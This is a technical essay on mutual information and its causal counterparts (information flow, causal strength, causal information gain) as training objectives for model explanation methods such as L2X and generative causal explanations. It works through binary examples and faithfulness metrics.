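# Causal counterparts of mutual information as objectives for learning explanations of models

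## What does a mutual-information explainer learn, and what would a causal one learn?

A classifier takes an input, such as a film review, an X-ray image or a row of medical measurements, and returns a probability for each of several classes. Many of the best classifiers are neural networks, and nobody can tell why one produced a particular output by reading its millions of parameters. Post-hoc explanation methods try to describe what a model's predictions depend on without changing the model. Some train a second model, the explainer, which learns from many inputs and the first model's outputs to produce an explanation for each input.

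Explanations of this kind take two main forms. A rationale is a subset of the input, such as ten words from a review or four patches of an image. The other form is a small set of latent factors, which are numbers that a generative model can use to build a complete input. Changing one factor might change the colour of a pictured object but not its shape. Training for either form requires a score that is high when the explanation is good, and since the late 2010s a common choice has been the mutual information between the explanation and the model's output. Mutual information measures association, but people who ask for an explanation usually want to know which parts of the input caused the model's output. Several researchers have therefore replaced mutual information with measures computed from interventions. Whether this helps depends partly on what mutual information captures.

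### Information in bits

Entropy measures uncertainty. For a variable Y with probabilities p(y),

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y),

which comes to 1 bit for a fair coin and about 0.47 bits for a coin that lands heads nine times in ten. Relative entropy, also known as Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares two distributions over the same outcomes:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log₂ [p(y)/q(y)].

The KL divergence D(p‖q) is the average number of extra bits needed to encode draws from p with a code designed for q. It is never negative and is zero only when p and q are identical.

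The mutual information between X and Y is the average drop in the entropy of Y when X becomes known. Equivalently, it is the relative entropy between the actual joint distribution and the one in which X and Y would be independent:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X) = D(p(x,y) ‖ p(x)p(y)).

Exchanging X and Y changes nothing, so the measure has no direction. Conditional mutual information, I(X;Y|Z) = H(Y|Z) − H(Y|X,Z), is what X adds about Y for someone who already knows Z. The chain rule puts the pieces together:

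I(X₁,X₂;Y) = I(X₁;Y) + I(X₂;Y|X₁).

For example, if Y is 1 exactly when two fair coin flips differ, the first flip alone gives 0 bits about Y, and the second gives 1 bit once the first is known.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use a simple model that shows the problem with this measure. The model returns its first input and ignores the second, f(x₁,x₂) = x₁, and in the data the two inputs always match, both 0 or both 1 with equal probability. The output Y then has 1 bit of entropy. Knowing either input removes all of it, so I(X₁;Y) = I(X₂;Y) = 1 bit, even though the model doesn't use X₂. An explainer that may name only one feature therefore gets the same score for either input.

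Refinements within information theory don't break this tie. Conditional mutual information gives I(X₁;Y|X₂) = 0, so it assigns no contribution to X₁, even though X₁ is the only input the model uses. *MCIR* (2026), an attribution method, takes the conditional information that a feature adds to a chosen neighbourhood of other features and divides it by the information in the feature and neighbourhood together. X₁ would score zero whenever its neighbourhood included X₂. *SMILE* (2026), a method for medical diagnosis, starts from a toy case in which two pairs of features carry high and similar information about the label, and adds a penalty on the amount of input that the selection retains. That can help when one candidate is simpler, but here both carry exactly 1 bit, so the penalty is the same for each.

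### Learning to Explain

Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, gave the mutual-information explainer its standard form, a method usually known as L2X. The model under explanation supplies a distribution P(Y|x) over classes for each input x. The user fixes a number k. The explainer reads x and returns a distribution over subsets S of k features, and training looks for the explainer that maximises

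I(X_S; Y),

where X_S stands for the values of the selected features. Y is the model's own output, so no human label enters. Chen and colleagues prove that the best possible explainer picks, for each x, the subset with the smallest value of E[log 1/P(Y|x_S) | x]. In coding terms, that is the subset which lets someone who sees only the selected features encode the model's output most briefly.

The difficulty is P(Y|x_S). It is the model's average output over all the inputs that share the selected values, weighted by how often they occur, and a model that accepts only complete inputs does not provide it. L2X therefore trains a second network, Q, to predict Y from the selected features. The mutual information splits as follows:

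I(X_S;Y) = H(Y) + E[log P(Y|X_S)]
= H(Y) + E[log Q(Y|X_S)] + E[D(P(Y|X_S) ‖ Q(Y|X_S))].

The last term is a relative entropy, so it cannot be negative, and dropping it leaves a lower bound. H(Y) depends only on the model and the data, so training just has to raise E[log Q(Y|X_S)], the ordinary log-likelihood of a classifier. This bound predates L2X. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) traces it to 2003 work by Barber and Agakov, and *Variational Information Maximization for Feature Selection* (2016) used it, with the roles of the two variables exchanged, to choose one set of features for a whole dataset.

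Maximising a lower bound on the mutual information is legitimate because the true value is always at least as high as the bound. Improving Q while the explainer stays the same only narrows the gap between them. The gap closes only when Q matches P(Y|X_S), as the short proof in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) also notes. If Q is flexible enough to do this, the best pair of networks contains an explainer that maximises the mutual information itself. This argument is weaker when Q is less flexible, because training may then settle on features that Q decodes easily over features that carry more information.

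Two practical obstacles remained. Choosing 10 words out of 400 allows more than 10¹⁹ subsets, far too many for separate predictors, so L2X uses a single network for all of them and feeds it the full-length input with zeros in the unselected places. The other obstacle is that picking a subset is a discrete step, through which no gradient can pass. The Gumbel-softmax trick replaces it with a smooth one. For each feature i with selection probability p_i, it draws noise G_i = −log(−log u_i), with u_i uniform between 0 and 1, and computes

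C_i = exp[(log p_i + G_i)/τ] / Σ_j exp[(log p_j + G_j)/τ].

At a low temperature τ (L2X uses 0.1), the vector C has one entry near 1 and the rest near 0, yet it still varies smoothly with the probabilities. L2X draws k such vectors, takes the largest entry at each position and multiplies the input by the result. Two draws can pick the same feature, so this selects at most k features. After training, the explainer ranks the features of a new input in one forward pass. LIME and Kernel SHAP, the best-known earlier methods that treat the model as a black box, run the model thousands of times per input.

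Chen and colleagues tested L2X on film reviews, using a network with 90% accuracy. They kept ten words per review, blanked the rest and ran the network again, and its prediction stayed the same over 90% of the time. People who saw only those ten words gave the same label as the network on 84.4% of 500 reviews. For a network that separates handwritten 3s from 8s, keeping four of 49 image patches preserved 95.8% of the predictions. However, rerunning the network on masked inputs differs from the training objective. Training concerned P(Y|x_S), an average over natural inputs that contain the selected words. The test replaced everything else with zeros, which is an experiment on the network and much closer to an intervention than to the association that L2X maximised.

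L2X is now mainly of historical interest, largely because Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) exposed a flaw in it in *Have We Learned to Explain?*. They trained L2X to select a single pixel from each image of a handwritten digit, and its prediction network still reached 96.0% accuracy. No single pixel identifies a digit, so the explainer had in effect classified the image itself and encoded the answer in the position of the pixel it selected. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) had described the same failure for text, where a selector can highlight the first word of every negative review and the last word of every positive one. Because the explainer looks at the whole input when it chooses a feature, the feature's position really does carry information about Y, so the variational bound is not the source of the failure.

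The flaw also lets an explanation omit features that determine which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. If a patient's troponin is abnormal, cardiac imaging is the relevant evidence about their risk, but if it is normal, the relevant evidence may be a chest X-ray. A jointly trained pair of networks can therefore convey the troponin result just by selecting one test or the other.

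Their remedy, REAL-X, trains the predictor on randomly chosen subsets before training the selector, so that the choice of positions carries no information. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) returns to joint training but replaces each unselected feature with a random draw from that feature's own distribution instead of a zero. It also lets the number of selected features vary between inputs, whereas L2X needs the same k for all of them. None of these changes affects the two-input example, where a well-trained predictor recovers Y perfectly from either X₁ or X₂, so both inputs remain equally good explanations.

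### What an intervention adds

In that example the two inputs always change together in the data, so no statistic of the data can distinguish them. Distinguishing them requires specifying which variables depend on which, as a structural causal model does. In the formulation used in *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026), each variable X is a function of its direct causes and its own noise term, and the noise terms are independent of each other. The model's graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect and must contain no cycles. An intervention, do(X = x), replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves the other functions unchanged. In the graph, this deletes the arrows that point into X.

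Observing X = x and setting X = x differ when something influences both X and Y. Such a variable is a confounder, and it creates a backdoor path, a route between X and Y that begins with an arrow into X. Conditioning on a variable along a route normally blocks the route. A collider, where two arrows meet head to head, behaves the other way round: the route through it is closed to begin with, and conditioning on the collider opens it. If a set of variables Z blocks every backdoor path and contains nothing that X affects, the backdoor adjustment formula recovers the effect of the intervention from observational data:

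p(y|do(x)) = Σ_z p(y|x,z) p(z).

Ordinary conditioning uses almost the same formula, p(y|x) = Σ_z p(y|x,z) p(z|x). Only the weights differ, because observing x changes which values of Z are likely and setting x does not.

Suppose now that in the two-input example X₂ agrees with X₁ only nine times in ten. The association weakens but stays substantial: I(X₂;Y) is about 0.53 bits, and p(Y=1|X₂=1) = 0.9. Whatever makes the inputs agree confounds X₂ with Y. Since X₁ lies on the backdoor path, adjusting for it is enough:

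p(Y=1|do(X₂=1)) = 0 × ½ + 1 × ½ = ½.

Setting X₂ to 0 gives ½ as well, so interventions on X₂ make no difference to the output, while do(X₁ = 1) makes the output 1 with certainty. (In the original version, with perfect agreement, the formula would fail on data alone, because no record would combine x₁ = 0 with x₂ = 1. Someone who has the model can simply run it on that pair.)

In general such conclusions are expensive. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, note that causal claims need assumptions beyond those of associational analysis, and the causal hierarchy theorem in *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* makes the point formally: observational data almost always leave questions about interventions undetermined. A classifier is an unusually easy case. Janzing and colleagues distinguish the true features of an object from the numbers that someone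 plugs into the algorithm. Those numbers cause the output, whatever causes what in the outside world, and nothing prevents an experimenter from changing them. For a set T of inputs this gives

E[Y|do(X_T = x_T)] = E[f(x_T, X_rest)],

where the remaining inputs follow their usual joint distribution, without conditioning on x_T. The random replacement in Hide&Seek resembles this recipe, except that the altered input goes to a newly trained predictor, which can learn to read X₂. The intervention that matters for an explanation runs the model under explanation.

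Intervening directly on a classifier's inputs can produce inputs that could never occur. O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020), in *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*, give the example of a loan applicant who learns that a negative number of late payments would have secured the loan. They avoid such cases by intervening on latent factors instead. A generative model maps factors α and β to an input X, and the classifier maps X to an output Y. They train the generative model so that α has a large influence on Y while α and β together reproduce the data. They warn that mutual information is in general a correlational measure, and they measure influence with information flow, which replaces the p(y|x) in mutual information with p(y|do(x)). Causal strength, the main alternative, instead cuts arrows in the causal graph.

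### The model's output and the true label

So far Y has been the output of a model. Much of the literature uses the same formulas with Y as the true label, and some of it allows both. Jethani and colleagues define the task so that the distribution of Y given the input can be that of the population or of a trained model. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues reject using the true label because they want to understand the classifier. The two choices of Y can give opposite answers to a causal question, though the difference can seem minor for a purely predictive objective because an accurate model's outputs resemble the labels.

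Martin and Haufe have an example that shows how. A patient eats breakfast before a diabetes test, and measured blood glucose follows

G = 85 + 0.4·C + 40·Y + U,

where C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast, Y is 1 for a diabetic and 0 otherwise, and U is noise with a standard deviation of 10. Take a reading of 125. After no carbohydrate at all it points to diabetes, since 85 + 40 = 125. After an intake of 100 it points to good health, since 85 + 0.4 × 100 = 125. A good classifier must therefore use C, and changing the value of C in its input can flip its answer. As an account of the model, "the large breakfast lowered the predicted risk" is correct. As an account of the disease it is absurd, because one breakfast neither causes nor prevents diabetes. Glucose is a collider between breakfast and disease, and conditioning on it creates an association between two things that are otherwise independent.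 Glucose itself is an effect of diabetes in this graph, so altering it would not change the label either.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) compared the two aims using Shapley values, which measure a feature's average effect on the expected output as features become known one at a time, in every possible order. Conditioning on the known features gives observational Shapley values, and intervening on them gives interventional ones. For a linear model that predicts mortality without using body mass index, the interventional version gave the index no credit, while the observational version gave it some because it correlates with waist circumference and other inputs the model uses. For a model that predicts loan default, they set each applicant's features to their average values in order of importance. The predicted odds of default fell far more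 under the interventional ranking than under the observational one.

A test with gene data gave the opposite result. The researchers simulated a drug response from 40 of 1,000 genes, fitted a sparse linear model, and found that the observational ranking recovered more of the 40. That result supports spreading credit over correlated genes when a model has arbitrarily picked a few of them. It doesn't show that observational credit finds causes in the world, and in the breakfast example it fails to. A causal explanation of a model needs little besides the model, but explaining a label causally requires causal knowledge about where the data came from.

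### Faithfulness and how to score it

Faithfulness belongs to the model's side of this divide. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, define it as the extent to which an explanation accurately reflects the model's behaviour for a particular input. It is not the same as plausibility, which is agreement with what people find convincing. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for language models that give rationales, introduced the two scores that most later work reports. Let m(x)_j be the probability that the model assigns to its predicted class j on the full input x, and let r be the rationale. Then

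sufficiency = m(x)_j − m(r)_j,

comprehensiveness = m(x)_j − m(x∖r)_j,

where m(r)_j is the probability when the model sees only the rationale, and m(x∖r)_j the probability when it sees everything else. A low sufficiency score is good, since it means that the rationale alone preserves the prediction. A high comprehensiveness score is good, since it means that the prediction suffers without the rationale.

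DeYoung and colleagues' baselines illustrate why plausibility is a poor substitute. On film reviews, ranking words by the model's attention weights matched human annotations better than ranking them by LIME (0.417 against 0.280 on their agreement measure). But LIME scored higher on comprehensiveness, averaged over several rationale lengths (0.187 against 0.129, with random rankings at 0.058), and about the same on sufficiency. The measures also have problems, and they can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

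Both scores are interventional, because they come from editing the input and running the model again, and they break the tie in the two-input example. Take the input (1, 1), with 0 as the blank value. The rationale X₁ gets the best possible scores, with sufficiency 0 and comprehensiveness 1. The rationale X₂ gets the worst, with sufficiency 1 and comprehensiveness 0, because deleting X₂ leaves the prediction unchanged, while keeping only X₂ changes it completely.

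*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* states the same two requirements in terms of information. A rationale R is sufficient if p(Y|R) = p(Y|X). It is comprehensive if the rest of the input, R^c, leaves more uncertainty about Y than R does by at least some constant h, so that H(Y|R^c) ≥ H(Y|R) + h. If h is above zero and the two inputs always agree, X₁ is not comprehensive, because X₂ alone still determines Y. Only a rationale containing both inputs meets both requirements, even though the model ignores one of them.

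## Which causal counterparts of mutual information exist, and when do they disagree with it?

Mutual information can be defined as a relative entropy or as an average drop in entropy, and the two definitions lead to different measures when interventions replace observations. Information flow and causal strength are based on relative entropy, and causal information gain is based on the drop in entropy. All three are measured in bits and can equal mutual information in the simplest case, where X is the only cause of Y. In other systems, they can differ from mutual information and from each other by one bit or more.

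### Information flow

Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, which became a journal article in 2008, start from the observation that two parts of a system can share information without any passing between them, because both got it from a common past. They compare the problem to tracking water in a river. Hydrologists add a dye that doesn't otherwise occur there, so any dye downstream must have come from the place where they added it. An intervention on X plays the part of the dye, since the value that the experimenter sets has no connection with anything upstream. The information flow from X to Y is

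I(X→Y) = Σ_x p(x) Σ_y p(y|do(x)) log₂ [ p(y|do(x)) / Σ_x′ p(x′) p(y|do(x′)) ].

It is computed by setting X to each value x, finding the resulting distribution of Y, and taking the relative entropy between that distribution and the average of all such distributions. These relative entropies are then averaged over x. Both averages weight x by p(x), the frequency with which X takes that value when nobody interferes. The result is the mutual information that an experimenter would find between X and Y after randomising X at those frequencies. It is never negative, because it is an average of relative entropies.

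Unlike mutual information, the flow has a direction. Ay and Polani prove that the flow from X to Y can be positive only if the graph contains a chain of arrows leading from X to Y. Two copies of the same fair bit have 1 bit of mutual information, but the flow between them is zero in both directions.

A more general version also fixes other variables Z by intervention, which Ay and Polani call imposing them:

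I(X→Y|do(Z)) = Σ_z p(z) Σ_x p(x|do(z)) Σ_y p(y|do(x),do(z)) log₂ [ p(y|do(x),do(z)) / Σ_x′ p(x′|do(z)) p(y|do(x′),do(z)) ].

If Z contains every variable except X and Y, the flow from X to Y with Z imposed is the direct effect of X on Y. Imposing a variable can reduce the flow. If X consists of two bits, one of which reaches Y directly and the other only through Z, imposing Z leaves only the flow from the first bit. Imposing a variable can also increase the flow. Suppose a fair bit W is copied to X₁ and X₂, and Y is 1 when X₁ and X₂ differ and 0 otherwise. Y is then always 0 regardless of W, so I(W→Y) = 0. With X₂ imposed, W controls only X₁, and the flow from W to Y becomes 1 bit.

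### Causal strength

Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying causal influences*, intervene on arrows instead of variables. They treat the arrow from X to Y as a wire and ask what would change if somebody cut it. The loose end at Y still needs an input, so they feed it independent random draws from p(x), the only distribution that someone with access to that wire alone could observe. If Z stands for the other direct causes of Y, the distribution after the cut is

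P_cut(x,y,z) = p(x,z) Σ_x′ p(y|x′,z) p(x′),

and the causal strength of the arrow is the relative entropy between the original distribution and this one:

C(X→Y) = D(P‖P_cut) = Σ p(x,y,z) log₂ [ p(y|x,z) / Σ_x′ p(y|x′,z) p(x′) ].

Their example is a vaccine that often fails in elderly people, who also request it more often. Cutting the arrow from vaccination to infection corresponds to giving out the same number of doses at random, regardless of age or wishes. Causal strength measures how far infections under the current distribution of doses depart from infections under the random one. The outer average is over the combinations of X and Z that actually occur, and the inner average is over independent draws of X. Causal strength is a relative entropy, so it cannot be negative.

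The definition comes with five postulates, which Janzing and colleagues consider natural without insisting that every reasonable measure must satisfy them:

- If a set of arrows has zero strength, deleting those arrows leaves a graph that still fits the distribution. (A graph fits if each variable is independent of everything it doesn't affect, given its direct causes.)
- If the whole graph is X → Y, the strength of the arrow is I(X;Y).
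- The strength of X → Y depends only on how Y responds to its direct causes and on the joint distribution of those causes. How the causes came to be correlated doesn't matter.
- The strength of X → Y is at least I(X;Y|Z), where Z again stands for the other direct causes of Y.
- If a set of arrows has zero strength, so does every subset of it.

Information flow violates several of these. Let Z be a fair bit, let X be a copy of Z with a 10% error rate, and let Y be 1 when X and Z differ. Setting X to either value makes Y a fair bit, so I(X→Y) = 0. Yet I(X;Y|Z) is 0.47 bits, and a graph without the arrow from X to Y would not fit the distribution. Imposing Z removes this problem, but the flow then depends on which variable copies the other. I(X→Y|do(Z)) is 0.47 bits if X copies Z and 1 bit if Z copies X, even though the joint distribution and the way Y responds to its causes are the same in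 both cases. If X copies Z, this flow shrinks to zero as the copying error does, although Y would behave quite differently without X.

The complaint about imposed flow matters less for a model's inputs. Overwriting one number in a classifier's input leaves the others unchanged, so the flow in this example would be 1 bit either way. The complaint about plain flow does apply to models, but it arises partly because plain flow answers a different question. Setting X alone has no effect on the distribution of Y here, and a user may want to know that. Causal strength is also limited, because it is defined only for arrows. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues chose information flow for their latent factors because such a factor affects the classifier's output only through the input it helps to generate. No arrow runs from the factor to the output, and cutting the arrow from the factor to the input would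 measure an effect on the input.

Causal strengths also don't add up like shares of a total. Janzing and colleagues describe a sender that transmits several copies of a fair bit to a receiver, which takes a majority vote. With three copies, cutting any single wire changes nothing, so each arrow has zero strength, but the three together have a strength of 1 bit. Likewise, if a classifier found the same fact in three places and decided by majority, each place would get a zero. For the exclusive-or of two fair bits, which is 1 when they differ, each arrow has a strength of 1 bit, which sums to 2 bits, but the pair together has only 1 bit. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) notes that causal strength meets all the postulates but does not attribute contributions, which it was not designed to do.

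### Causal information gain

Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2023), in *Causal Entropy and Information Gain for Measuring Causal Control*, wanted to measure how closely someone could fix the value of Y by intervening on X. Their measure requires an intervention protocol X′, a distribution over the values to which X will be set. With p′(x) for its probabilities, the causal entropy of Y is the average uncertainty that remains after the intervention, and causal information gain is the reduction from the original entropy:

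H_c(Y|do(X∼X′)) = Σ_x p′(x) H(Y|do(x)),

I_c(Y|do(X∼X′)) = H(Y) − H_c(Y|do(X∼X′)).

Griffiths and colleagues proposed an earlier version of this idea in the philosophy of science in 2015. Their version gives every intervention equal probability, while Simoes and colleagues allow any intervention protocol.

Causal information gain and mutual information disagree in the example of an ice-cream shop whose sales depend on warm weather and advertising. The number of people in shorts also depends on the weather but has no effect on sales. Its mutual information with sales is 0.56 bits, against 0.41 for advertising, so choosing an intervention by mutual information would favour changing what people wear. The causal information gain is zero for shorts and 0.41 bits for advertising.

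However, the gain can be negative. Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2024), in *Fundamental Properties of Causal Entropy and Information Gain*, give an example without any confounding. X is 1 in a tenth of cases. Y is always 0 when X is 0, and a fair coin when X is 1. Left alone, Y is 1 in only 5% of cases and has an entropy of about 0.29 bits. A protocol that sets X to 1 half the time leaves an average of 0.5 bits, so the gain is about −0.21 bits. (The paper prints 2.04 bits for the original entropy, which is impossible for a variable with two values, but its conclusion stands.)

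The reason becomes clear from a comparison with information flow. Let Y′ be the outcome once X follows the protocol. Simoes and colleagues prove that the causal entropy is the entropy of Y′ that remains when the value of X is known. The flow at the protocol's frequencies is therefore H(Y′) − H_c, which gives

I_c = flow at the protocol's frequencies − [H(Y′) − H(Y)].

The bracketed term is the uncertainty that the interventions introduce. In the example, the flow is 0.31 bits, but randomising X raises the entropy of Y from 0.29 to 0.81 bits. This increase of 0.52 bits more than cancels the flow.

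A zero gain doesn't rule out an effect either. If setting X changes the chance that Y = 1 from 10% to 90%, the gain is zero because the entropy of Y stays the same. The gain can also grow along a causal chain, which mutual information cannot do. In a chain X → Y → Z from the 2024 paper, always setting X to one particular value reduces the entropy of Y by half a bit and that of Z by a full bit, because the values of Y that remain possible all lead to the same Z. The flow under that protocol is zero for both, since X never varies. These properties suit a measure of control but are awkward for scoring explanations, because an explainer trained on the gain could ignore an input that turns a confident "no" into an equally confident "yes".

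### The measures on binary examples

Small examples let us calculate the disagreements exactly. In each one, X₁ and X₂ are inputs to a model, so setting one does not change the other's distribution. Every X is a fair bit on its own.

In the first example, Y copies X₁, and X₂ equals X₁ 90% of the time. Intervening on X₂ doesn't change Y, so the information flow from X₂ to Y is zero, even though their mutual information is 0.53 bits. With the arrow from X₁ to Y intact, the model assigns probability 1 to the actual output. Cutting that arrow reduces the probability to ½, so the causal strength of X₁ is log₂(1/½) = 1 bit.

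If X₂ is a perfect copy of X₁, then I(X₁;Y|X₂) is zero, but the causal strength of X₁ is still 1 bit. The cut gives the model values of X₁ drawn independently of X₂, so the output matches the original only half the time.

If Y is instead the exclusive-or of two independent fair bits, Y is equally likely to be 0 or 1 after observing or setting either bit alone, so mutual information, flow and gain are all zero for each bit. The two bits together determine Y, and cutting either arrow makes Y random even when both are known, so the measure based on cutting arrows is 1 bit for each.

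In another case, which combines copying with the exclusive-or, X₂ always equals X₁ in the data and Y is 1 only when they differ, so Y is always 0. Setting X₁ by hand makes Y random, raising its entropy from 0 to 1 bit.

| Model and inputs | Input scored | Mutual information | Conditional mutual information, given the other input | Information flow | Flow with the other input imposed | Causal strength | Causal information gain |
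|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y = X₁; X₂ agrees 90% of the time | X₁ | 1 | 0.47 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| | X₂ | 0.53 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Y = X₁; X₂ is a perfect copy | X₁ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| | X₂ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Y = exclusive-or of independent bits | either | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Y = exclusive-or of a bit and its copy | either | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

All values are in bits, and the gains are the same for every protocol. The causal measures are all zero for an input that the model ignores, while neither form of mutual information identifies the used input when the two inputs are copies. But plain flow can miss interactions. When the model computes the exclusive-or of two independent bits, plain flow provides no signal to an explainer that may choose only one of them. If the explainer may choose both, the flow from the pair is 1 bit.

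### When the causal and plain measures coincide

Suppose that X has no causes in the graph. The joint distribution is then p(x) multiplied by one factor for each other variable, namely its probability given its direct causes. Observing X = x means dividing this product by p(x). Intervening means deleting the factor p(x) and writing the constant x into the others. Both operations leave the same product, and summing out everything except Y gives

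p(y|do(x)) = p(y|x).

The same equality holds if X does have causes, as long as no backdoor path between X and Y is open. Substituting it into the definition of flow turns the denominator into Σ_x′ p(x′)p(y|x′) = p(y), so that

I(X→Y) = Σ p(x) p(y|x) log₂ [p(y|x)/p(y)] = I(X;Y).

Causal information gain has the same value if the protocol also uses the natural frequencies p(x), because the interventions then leave the distribution of Y unchanged.

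Latent factors that a generative model draws independently satisfy this condition, and O'Shaughnessy and colleagues prove that for them information flow equals mutual information. They also prove that the imposed version equals conditional mutual information. The complete input of a classifier satisfies the condition too, since the only other influence on the output is the random draw of a class, so mutual information between the whole input and the output needs no causal correction. Parts of the input may not satisfy it, because the other parts can be confounders. The L2X objective would be a causal quantity for a fixed subset of features that is independent of the rest, but subsets of words in a review or pixels in an image rarely are.

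Causal strength reduces to a different quantity. Subtracting conditional mutual information from its definition cancels p(y|x,z), which leaves

C(X→Y) − I(X;Y|Z) = Σ p(y,z) log₂ [ p(y|z) / Σ_x′ p(y|x′,z) p(x′) ].

The right-hand side is a relative entropy between two distributions of Y given Z, averaged over Z, so it is never negative. If X and Z are independent, p(x′) = p(x′|z), the denominator becomes p(y|z), and the logarithm is zero, so causal strength equals I(X;Y|Z). If X and Z are dependent, conditional mutual information can underestimate the influence of X. In the first example the two terms are 0.47 and 0.53 bits, and with a perfect copy the correction term is the whole bit.

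Independence therefore makes both causal measures ordinary information quantities, but it doesn't make them equal to each other. For independent X and Z, the chain rule gives

I(X;Y|Z) = I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y),

so causal strength exceeds flow by I(X;Z|Y), the dependence between the inputs that appears once the output is known. In the exclusive-or this is the full bit, since anyone who knows Y and one input can work out the other. Choosing between the measures is largely a choice about whether an input should get credit for effects that it has only in combination with others.

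### Interventions on a model are queries

In most of science, the hard part of computing a causal measure is identification, which means working out p(y|do(x)) from observational data and an assumed graph. Ay and Polani give an example where this is impossible. They describe two mechanisms that take X₁ and its perfect copy X₂ as inputs. The first always outputs X₁. The second outputs X₁ when the inputs agree and tosses a coin when they differ. Since the inputs always agree in the observational data, both mechanisms generate exactly the same data, and an observer could not tell them apart however many records they collected. But when X₂ is set by intervention, the information flow from X₁ is 1 bit for the first mechanism and 0.31 bits for the second.

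Anyone who can run the mechanism can resolve this by entering 0 and 1 a few times. Someone explaining a trained model can run it, so they need no causal graph of the outside world. They can estimate p(y|do(x_S)) for a set S of features by overwriting those features with x_S in records from the data, running the model on each altered record and averaging the output probabilities. To measure the causal strength of one input, they can shuffle its values between records and compare the model's original outputs with its average outputs over many shuffles. Neither calculation needs a second network like the one in L2X, though both can need many runs of the model.

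Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, ask when such queries also identify causes in the world. They study the average change in a prediction when a binary feature goes from 0 to 1 and the other features stay as they are. A non-zero average identifies a direct cause of the real outcome if four conditions hold:

- the data contain no independences beyond those that the causal graph implies;
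- the model reproduces the true conditional probabilities exactly;
- no relevant variable is missing;
- none of the features is an effect of the outcome.

Hidden causes can produce false positives, and a hidden cause with no observed parent or effect rules out the causal reading altogether. The condition on independences is strong enough to exclude the exclusive-or of two fair bits, where the change is +1 half the time and −1 the other half, so it averages to zero. A claim about the model alone requires none of the four conditions.

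### Choosing the distribution of interventions

Running the model gives the output for any input, but each measure also depends on a distribution over inputs, which the model doesn't determine. Consider a classifier whose output is 1 exactly when a rare flag is present, in 1% of inputs. At natural frequencies, the flow from the flag is 0.08 bits. If the experimenter sets the flag half the time, the flow is 1 bit, which is also the channel capacity, the largest mutual information that any distribution over the flag could produce. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues call this the distinction between factual and potential influence. They prefer natural frequencies, partly because the effects of rare values are hard to estimate from sparse data. That is a weak reason when someone can query the model at will. Natural frequencies still seem right for explaining a model's everyday behaviour, but they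 would be a poor choice for finding a hidden trigger that an attacker planted.

Intervening on several inputs at once also requires choosing whether to preserve their correlation. In the last example of the table, drawing both inputs together from the data always produces matching bits and a constant output, so the flow from the pair is zero. Drawing them independently gives 1 bit. Causal strength uses independent draws when it cuts several arrows. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues contrast this with an earlier measure that preserved the correlation between the cut ends. Under that measure, removing both arrows in this example would have had no effect. Independent draws show everything the model could do, including how it behaves on inputs it will never receive.

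The inputs left out of the intervention also need a distribution. Janzing and colleagues' 2019 paper on feature relevance keeps the usual one. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) deliberately drops the distinction between real features and model inputs, and lets an intervention on one feature change the features that it causes in the world. The difference can be large. Suppose that in the first example X₁ agrees with X₂ because X₂ causes it. Overwriting X₂ in the model's input has no effect, so the flow is zero. Changing X₂ in the world changes X₁ nine times in ten, and through it the output, so the flow is 0.53 bits, exactly the mutual information. Someone who wants to change their own circumstances to get a different decision may need the larger figure, but it implies that the model uses X₂. The model ignores X₂, so a measure that is faithful to the model must give zero.

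When a generative model supplies the latent factors, its designer chooses their distribution, often without treating this as a choice about interventions. *Unsupervised Causal Binary Concepts Discovery with VAE for Black-box Model Explanation* (Tran, Fukuchi and colleagues, 2021) explains image classifiers with switches that add or remove parts of a picture, such as the strokes of a letter. Generative models usually draw such factors independently, but strokes occur together, as the middle and bottom strokes do in an E. Tran and colleagues therefore estimated the joint distribution of the switches from the dataset and used it in the information flow. The flow from all the switches together still equals mutual information, because correlation within the group doesn't confound the group as a whole.

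The experiments tested both distributions on a classifier of handwritten digits, with ten training runs each, and measured how often flipping a switch changed the predicted class. With independent draws, some runs had high estimated information but few changes of class. The two quantities agreed better under the estimated distribution.

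## What happens when information flow is maximised over learned latent factors?

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues explain a classifier with a variational autoencoder (VAE), which is a pair of neural networks trained together. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of latent factors, and the decoder rebuilds the image from that list. After training, the decoder can also turn random factors into new images that resemble the training data. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues split the factors into K called α, which should control whatever the classifier responds to, and L called β, which cover the remaining variation. In their causal graph, α and β both point to the image X, and X points to the classifier's output Y.

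The user sees the explanation as a row of images. One factor moves through a range of values while the others stay fixed, and the classifier labels each decoded image. If changing a factor in α closes the loops of a 3 and turns it into an 8, the user learns that the loops matter to the classifier.

### The training objective

Training looks for the generator g that maximises

C(α,Y) + λ·D(p(g(α,β)), p(X)).

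C is the information flow from α to Y. D measures how closely the generated images match the data, and for a VAE it is the usual lower bound on the log-likelihood of the training images. The weight λ sets the balance between them. Maximising C alone could produce images that greatly change the classifier's output but never occur in practice, while D alone does not train the generator to separate the factors that affect the classifier's output from the rest.

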